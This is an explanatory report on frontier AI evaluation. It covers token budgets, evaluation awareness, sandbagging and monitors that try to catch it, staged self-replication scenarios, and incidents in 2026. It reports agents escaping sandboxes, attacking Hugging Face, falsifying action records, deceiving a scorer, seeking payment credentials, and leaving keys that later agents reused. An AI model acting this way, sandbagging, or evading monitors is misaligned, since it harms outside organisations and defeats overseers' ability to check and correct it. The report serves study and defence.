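Larger budgets can matter even more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. This was a third-party study, mostly by Institute staff. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarised earlier work when a run grew too long for the model's memory. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark in the main experiment. Larger budgets helped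 greatly in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and newer models usually gained more from them.

According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the agent needed no special skill to get them.

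A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. The Institute estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

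The Institute sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. When it measured time horizons in cybersecurity, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap the models passed too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. The capped figures are useful for comparing models but understate what each one can do.

Extra tokens would probably help more with some steps of replication than with others. The Institute found the largest gains on tasks where agents could check their own work, and almost none on a medical benchmark. An agent can check whether a copy is running much more easily than whether anyone has noticed it, so extra tokens might help an agent install a copy where it had previously failed, but not help it much to hide the copy.

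### Allowing for later improvements

People keep improving scaffolds and training methods after a test ends. Evaluators allow for this with a safety margin, by setting the alarm threshold below the level they consider dangerous or by assuming some future progress. METR published research in March 2024 to help decide how large the margin should be, and in its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it allowed for six months of further progress.

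The Institute's results suggest that a six-month margin can't compensate for a test that allows far too few tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80 percent success rate. The Institute had earlier estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, while the margin covers an increase of only about 2.4 times.

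Developers often explain their safety margins poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 percent for explaining how its assessments account for later enhancements, because it mentioned a "safety buffer" but gave little detail on how it had set one. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), developers also mostly reassess a model after further training, so a much better scaffold can increase the same model's abilities without prompting a new test.

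### Evaluation awareness

Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators want to know how often models recognise one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to find out. An evaluator can ask the model, count how often it mentions a test unprompted in its chain of thought, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

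Asking models whether they were being tested can suggest that evaluation awareness rose from one model to the next, even when counting their spontaneous mentions of a test suggests that it fell. When the AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 percent of the time, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. But asking may overstate awareness, because the question can raise a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

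Published rates of test awareness vary widely, and most count only awareness that a model puts into words. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, 48 percent of samples included reasoning by GPT-5 about how the test would be graded. In 14 percent, its reasoning identified the test as one of alignment (whether its aims match what people intend). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that each of six open-weight models voiced awareness in at most 6.1 percent of outputs. The models and prompts differed, so these figures don't show that open-weight models are less aware.

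Reading a model's internal activity would help when the model recognises a test but doesn't say so, but Donnelly and colleagues found that this does not yet work reliably. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could predict the sign from the model's internal activity consistently better than chance.

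The modified model is least informative about agent tasks, the kind of test that matters for replication. It added its sign of test awareness to 99.7 percent of its answers on one set of exam questions, but to almost none on two sets of agent tasks. On one of the agent sets, the original model's output had mentioned a suspicion of being in a test 13.5 percent of the time. The sign may therefore fail to appear when a model is aware of being tested during long practical tasks.

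### Looking for sandbagging

Models can sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a knowledge test and then told them to reach specific lower scores. Models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were more susceptible. Researchers have also induced sandbagging by leading models to believe that a high score would get them shut down, according to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

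There is much less evidence of sandbagging in ordinary tests. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests, and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed the test and acted differently. If the monitor could catch every instance of open reasoning about underperforming, finding none in 2,700 transcripts would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent. This limit doesn't cover models that underperform without writing down their intention.

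METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT to find out how good such monitors are. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents at work on 403 tasks, from 21 models. Some show behaviour that could spoil a test:

- 103 unprompted examples of cheating
- 32 unprompted examples of agents giving up with ample resources left
- 1,505 examples of sandbagging and similar behaviour that METR produced with prompts

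Most of the remaining runs are presumed harmless, and METR estimates that about 6 percent of the unreviewed ones are mislabeled. Hand-checked harmless runs serve as the comparison. When METR accepted false alarms on 5 percent of harmless runs, its best monitors caught 87 percent of the cheating and 78 percent of the sandbagging. Hiding the chain of thought from the monitors made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but had little effect on detecting cheating, which usually leaves traces in an agent's code.

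An evaluator using a monitor with those error rates would still have to check many false alarms. If an agent sandbagged in 10 runs out of 1,000, the monitor would flag about 8 of them along with about 50 honest runs, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

The 78 percent figure is probably too optimistic for real sandbagging. METR found no severe unprompted cases to include, so it prompted one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to produce all the sandbagging examples and had another model edit out references to the instructions. Many of the examples are obvious because the agent plans its mistakes in writing. METR warned that some real sandbagging might be impossible to detect from transcripts, because it could look just like the work of a weaker model.

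In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility directly. The researchers came from the Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, so a developer helped run the study. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training any of the models. It classified one of the five models correctly.

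The second team was confident that only one of the models was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. It had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The team also suspected all three honest models. One of these was a copy of a weak model with extra layers that did nothing, and the team had expected it to be more capable than it was.

Much of the team's evidence came from comparing models' scores under different conditions. The team tried many prompts, looking for a suspiciously large improvement that might reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but honest models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task. After the contest, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, but this didn't reliably separate sandbagging models from honest ones. Methods based on internal activity did better on one sandbagging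 model but also reacted to harmless quirks of style.

Comparing an agent's score with chance works only on multiple-choice tests. An agent that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the agent knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform mostly favoured particular answer positions. The method is also little help with replication, because guessing almost never produces a working copy, so an agent would score zero whether it was unable to replicate or chose not to.

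Training was the most effective method Taylor and colleagues tried. The second team trained a model repeatedly on one correct demonstration of a test task, then measured the model again. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train models this way, the team found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that training on a single demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 points, and by much more on a simple game.

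These gains in honest models make it difficult to prove that a model was sandbagging. They matter less for assessing risk, because a score that rises after one demonstration shows that the model needs little training to display the ability, whatever held it back before. But the demonstration has to match the task. One of the sandbagging models underperformed on a single type of cyber task, and training it on other tasks did not help. An evaluator would therefore need a correct demonstration of each replication skill and permission to train the model, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. Sandbagging that a model develops on its own might also be harder to remove than sandbagging that the researchers trained into it.

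### Whether a weak model would give itself away

Some evidence suggests that current models cannot yet sandbag without showing it. To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test, decide to hold back and make believable mistakes, which may require written reasoning. In spring 2026 METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and were much weaker at stealth than at engineering. In earlier METR experiments, models trying to mislead a monitor about which scientific problem they were solving nearly always stated their plan prominently in their reasoning.

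Weaker models have also been clumsy at underperforming on purpose. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters followed an instruction to underperform by favouring certain answer positions, which is easy to spot. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models*, models wrote that they intended to underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code.

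The problem with this argument is that failing takes much less skill than succeeding. A model may need pages of reasoning to break into a server but can give up halfway with hardly any. The AI Security Institute has confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the leaders, can sandbag subtly when researchers induce them to. The sandbagger that Taylor's second team wanted to deploy was also built on an older open-weight model, though people had trained it to sandbag.

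The 2026 findings therefore support the narrower claim that a model nobody has trained to hide its intentions will probably reveal an elaborate plan to sandbag if the evaluator can read its full reasoning. They don't show that any weak model would reveal that it was sandbagging. Even the narrower claim may not last, since Opus 4.6 became better at identifying tests while mentioning them less. In a staged study by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly spoiled an experiment it objected to, and admitted this only when asked directly.

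In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. It added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

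## Whether agents try without being told to

In most of the tests described so far, somebody told the agent what to do. Whether an agent would copy itself or take resources without such an instruction is a question of propensity, and researchers have two main sources of evidence about it. They can stage a situation that gives the agent a reason to misbehave and watch what it does. They can repeat such a test as often as they like, but the situation may not resemble anything real. They can also study real incidents, in which an agent did something its developer had not asked for and did not want. These usually happen in conditions nobody planned, and they become evidence only if somebody notices and reports them.

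### Staged scenarios

Apollo Research published the best-known early scenarios in December 2024. In one, the researchers gave a model a goal and let it find memos saying that a new model with a different goal would soon replace it. The model could reach the server where the replacement would run. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights onto that server, though the files were dummies. OpenAI's o1 tried this in about 2 percent of runs. All of these models are long out of date.

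Later scenarios look more like ordinary work. The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines agents that manage a service while resources are short or while they face repeated threats of termination. When a service is overloaded, its owner may want the agent to start more copies, so the worrying result is far more copies than the load requires. An agent threatened with termination might copy itself to protect itself or to keep the service running. To tell these motives apart, testers would need a version in which the agent is shut down and the service continues without it.

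The usual objection to staged scenarios is that they encourage the behaviour they are meant to test for. A few pages of text give the model a motive, a threat, a convenient means of escape and little else to do. The model may treat the situation as a story and continue it in the obvious way. METR gave evidence from such scenarios little weight in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026.

Researchers can partly answer the objection by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. The AI Security Institute did this with 23 models in 11 environments. It compared strategic factors, such as a conflict between the agent's goal and its instructions, with incidental details that would not matter to an agent planning how to achieve its goal. Both explained about equal amounts of the models' behaviour. The models were therefore not just reacting to the wording, but incidental details mattered so much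 that a rate measured in one scenario is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating at an unusually high rate in June.

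Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation, investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

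Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the academic paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to pass the check by deception. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

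The Decoder reported that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or login details more generally. These counts are approximate because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the agents' reasoning and did not have time to check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

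The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

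OpenAI says that by July 13 the agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used a cloud machine rented by someone else and a stranger's storage account. This is fairly clearly resource acquisition, although the agents did it for a test.

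Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any agent copying its weights. The models ran on OpenAI's processors throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack soon slowed.

The agents' projects, however, outlasted the agents. The agent that started the message board passed a file of its findings to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent later directed hundreds of others. On July 19, agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. A persistence test that follows a single agent would miss this, because the projects continued through notes and keys that any later agent could pick up.

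OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet during training, using tips from an earlier message board | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
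| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package server, on which they had administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 19–20 | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

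Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents in early July.

Hugging Face could not have known that the attack was unintended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as it would have if the attacker were human. A victim's records can show what an agent did, but establishing whether anyone told it to do so requires the prompt and the agent's reasoning, which only the developer had.

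### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identified three incidents, in 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

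These agents didn't have to break out of anything. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the exercise and the prompt said that there was no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. A single agent worked alone in each run, for between 10 and 34 hours. The models in the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real:

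| Model | What it obtained | How it treated evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Access to a security company's systems, after publishing a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
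| Internal research model | Access to one company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run includes the clearest attempt to get money in any of these incidents. The model needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the email address. Anthropic reports that it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. These attempts failed, and it found a free email service instead. Nobody had asked the model to obtain funds, and it stopped trying once it had another way to get an address. An agent can evidently start looking for resources because of a minor obstacle in an ordinary task.

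Nobody outside Anthropic had reported the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Mythos 5 had published its package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but nobody traced it to the agent. The earliest incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

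Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. After further work, it concluded that the models' writing alone did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

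The best evidence for the revised view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the run and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the run, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

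The same method weakened the most reassuring result. The internal research model had stopped the attack on its own, and in July Anthropic had taken this as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

A model may misbehave in a staged test because it has guessed that nothing is at stake, as critics reasonably point out. These findings suggest that it may misbehave on the real internet for the same reason, if it can convince itself that the internet is a simulation. Although bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test is then weak evidence of a model's goals, it is somewhat better evidence of what the model might do.

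### Two cases with quicker detection

In an earlier incident, researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training with reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts), had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. None of its tasks called for either. When the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, but then traced the traffic to ROME by matching the alerts with records of the agent's actions. The behaviour had recurred over several runs. The researchers described it as a side effect of training and did not say how much compute or money was involved.

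ROME's cryptocurrency mining is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's reasoning. Mining produces income that could be spent on anything, so it resembles the first stage of METR's threat model more closely than the break-ins at Hugging Face do. But mining software is also common in the kinds of computer records that models learn from, and an agent trying commands at random might run it without any plan for the proceeds.

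In July 2026, the AI Security Institute itself discovered the incident that led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to Cyber Daily, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The Institute began its investigation within an hour of discovering the activity.

### From incidents to rates

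An incident proves that a behaviour can occur outside a staged test. It rarely shows how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went undetected or unreported, and often nobody knows how many chances the agents had to do it.

The Institute's incident is unusual because the total number of runs is known. It occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 15 percent. This rate covers only one challenge with some safeguards turned off, and it averages over several models that probably behaved differently.

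Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It would be a mistake to read this as the propensity of Claude models to attack strangers. The frequency of incidents depends on two things:

frequency of incidents = frequency of opportunities × chance that the agent takes one

Suppose one agent gets a real opportunity in one run in 20,000 and takes it 80 percent of the time, while another gets a real opportunity in one run in 250 and takes it 1 percent of the time. Both average one incident per 25,000 runs, but the first agent is far more dangerous to put in a new environment, where opportunities may be common.

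Anthropic tried to measure the second factor directly by building a simulated version of the exercise Mythos 5 had been given. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Still, the gap between one in 23,500 and 80 percent shows that an incident count can greatly understate how often a model takes harmful actions when it has the opportunity.

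In the OpenAI incident, the problem is that the agents influenced one another. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6 percent used the message board and 3.5 percent attacked Hugging Face. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Neither attack rate measures how often an agent decides to attack by itself. The agents read one another's messages and followed one another's assignments, so for estimating propensity, 700 agents that all found the same board are much closer to one observation than to 700.

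Propensity also varies with the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that customers use. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, and customers can write different instructions, but the result suggests that tests with reduced safeguards poorly estimate the rate in ordinary use.

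Undetected cases probably make up a substantial share of the total. Anthropic's new monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as not real. Disclosure is also voluntary. METR acknowledged that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

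### How training can produce the behaviour

Both companies have looked for the causes in training, where a model may be rewarded for an answer it got by cheating. OpenAI found cases in which agents had been rewarded for breaking rules or taking over parts of their environment to finish a task. It also found that this kind of probing had become more common over the course of one of the training runs behind its internal model. Agents had also learned to leave each other notes, which OpenAI thinks began as a by-product of teaching them to work in teams.

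A correlation within one training run can't show that the rewards caused the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was rewarded, then put it in simulations partly based on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

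The usual objection to staged scenarios, that they invite the behavior, has less force in this experiment because both versions of the model faced the same invitation and only one acted on it to that extent. The result is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can produce an agent that attacks other systems to finish a task. It doesn't show that this happened with Mythos 5, and Anthropic found no single root cause for that model's biased reasoning. Flawed training environments are common, though. In spring 2026 Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of those it was using, for problems ranging from rewarded cheating to broken tasks.

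An agent shaped in this way would take whatever helped it finish its task, even if it had no wish to survive or spread. In a long or impossible task, that might include money, login details or other people's computers. Most threat models for replication assume an agent that wants to keep running. The incidents suggest that agents could acquire some of the same resources long before they had such a goal, and might give them up as soon as the task ended.

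### Whether any agent has sought lasting power

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also drew on a collection of incidents. It found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. But as of May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, METR knew of no egregious attempt by an agent to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The finding still holds on the published evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that agents pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. The ROME agent's mining is the hardest case to reconcile with the finding, but nobody has shown that the agent had any use for the money.

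However, the finding is less reassuring than it was in May. An agent trying to pass a test can take control of a lot in the process, and some agents at OpenAI valued general-purpose access for its own sake or because it might help the other agents. They also tried to deceive the scorer about what they had done. METR found that the agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of their actions. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and it might have missed more skilful ones.

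OpenAI and METR also agreed on a scope for the investigation that excluded the questions most relevant to power-seeking: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation ended on July 13, six days before agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account is therefore the only basis for saying that there were no known attempts to gain lasting power in that later episode. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred.

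One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The suggestion that it may be the last is a prediction that later agents may be better at hiding. This incident can't show whether they will be, because OpenAI's agents discussed it openly in their own reasoning.

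## What evaluators are allowed to see

METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let its investigators read what the agents had written while they worked. Evaluators who test a model before its release usually see less. Many can only send it text and read the output, which is called black-box access. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lets them do some of this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model.

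### One failed task at each level of access

Suppose that evaluators give an agent $100 and tell it to open an account with a simulated cloud provider and rent a server. In 20 runs, it refuses 12 times and fails eight times. (All the results in this example are invented.)

Evaluators testing the finished product can conclude very little about the agent's ability from these eight failures. The model may have learned in training to refuse such tasks, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. By the formula used earlier for repeated failures, eight failures are also compatible with any success rate up to about 31 percent.

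Some developers give evaluators a version without refusals, often called a helpful-only model, and switch off the filters. If the agent now attempts the task in all 20 runs and fails every time, refusals can't explain the result, and the highest success rate compatible with it falls to about 14 percent. The agent may lack the skill, but it may also have a poor scaffold, be taking a broken test or be failing on purpose.

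The raw chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether an agent failed a task because the test was faulty or because it was sandbagging, which means failing on purpose. An agent that writes that it would rather not succeed is sandbagging. If it writes instead that it is still waiting for a confirmation email that the simulated provider never sends, the evaluators can repair the test.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case where an evaluator who saw only a model's answers would have been more reassured than Apollo Research, which also saw its reasoning. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment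 test, compared with none in the control samples.

Grey-box access may include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. If the agent can continue only by choosing an unusual command that the model gives a probability of 0.1 percent, evaluators would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, they could read the figure directly. This works for a single step, but an agent can complete a long task in so many ways that no single probability gives its chance of success.

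Evaluators who can train the model further could train it on a few correct demonstrations. If it then rents the server in 15 of 20 runs, it needed little help, whatever the reason for its earlier failures. If it still fails, inability becomes the more likely explanation, provided the evaluators trained it competently.

Evaluators who have a model's weights on their own machines can run as many trials as their budget allows and test whether the model can copy its own weights, a test Palisade could not run on Claude or GPT. They can also study the model's internal activity, though methods for interpreting it are still unreliable.

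Earlier checkpoints, versions saved partway through training, can show whether the model once had the ability. If one of them rented the server in eight of 20 runs, later training either weakened the skill or taught the model not to use it. Training records might help show which. They could also show whether the developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If so, an innocent-looking chain of thought would be weak evidence.

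| Access | What evaluators can check | What could still explain the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | How the agent responds to an ordinary customer | Refusal, filters, a faulty test, a poor scaffold, sandbagging, lack of skill |
| Version without refusals or filters | Whether refusals or filters caused the failure | A faulty test, a poor scaffold, sandbagging, lack of skill |
| Raw chain of thought | Many faults in the test; sandbagging that the model plans in writing | A poor scaffold, unwritten sandbagging, lack of skill |
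| Further training | Whether a few demonstrations bring out the ability | Poor training, lack of skill |
| Weights | Results from many more trials and from internal activity | Intentions that current methods can't detect, lack of skill |
| Earlier checkpoints and training records | Whether and how training changed the ability | Causes that the developer did not record |

Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research expected the necessary experiments on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to take too long, so it gave no formal assessment before the model's release. The AI Security Institute had three working days with the same model, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment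 Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked.

### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many inputs that evaluators can test only a tiny share of them, and the results depend on which ones they think to try. Black-box tests can therefore prove that failures exist but not that there are none.

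Further training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so a refusal in a black-box test provides little evidence about what the model would do if someone stole and retrained it. Deeper access also makes the search for attacks more efficient. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose internals they could see, and then trying them on the closed ones.

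Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Such tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system would actually behave. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum may not be enough for every purpose.

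How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Black-box access is enough to show that an agent can rent a server. To support a claim that it can't, the most useful addition is probably permission to train the model further, because this doesn't require interpreting the model's internals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation methods are imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but showing that an agent can't do something is hard regardless of their interests.

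### Why developers hold back

Deeper access could make a model easier to steal or misuse. An outsider can work out details of a closed model's design from its token probabilities, and may be able to reconstruct some of its weights with access to its internal activity. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. A leak of that model's weights would complete the first step of METR's threat model.

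Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

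Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. An evaluator that works with several companies might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

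Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. The company's employees have to prepare the access, supervise it and answer questions, often while they are trying to finish the model. A longer evaluation can delay the release, or leave evaluators testing a different version from the one the company eventually sells.

Concerns about security and secrecy justify controlling evaluators' access more than they justify refusing it. A developer could let evaluators run their own analyses on its servers without letting them copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Under another proposal, evaluators would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts could require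 confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing.

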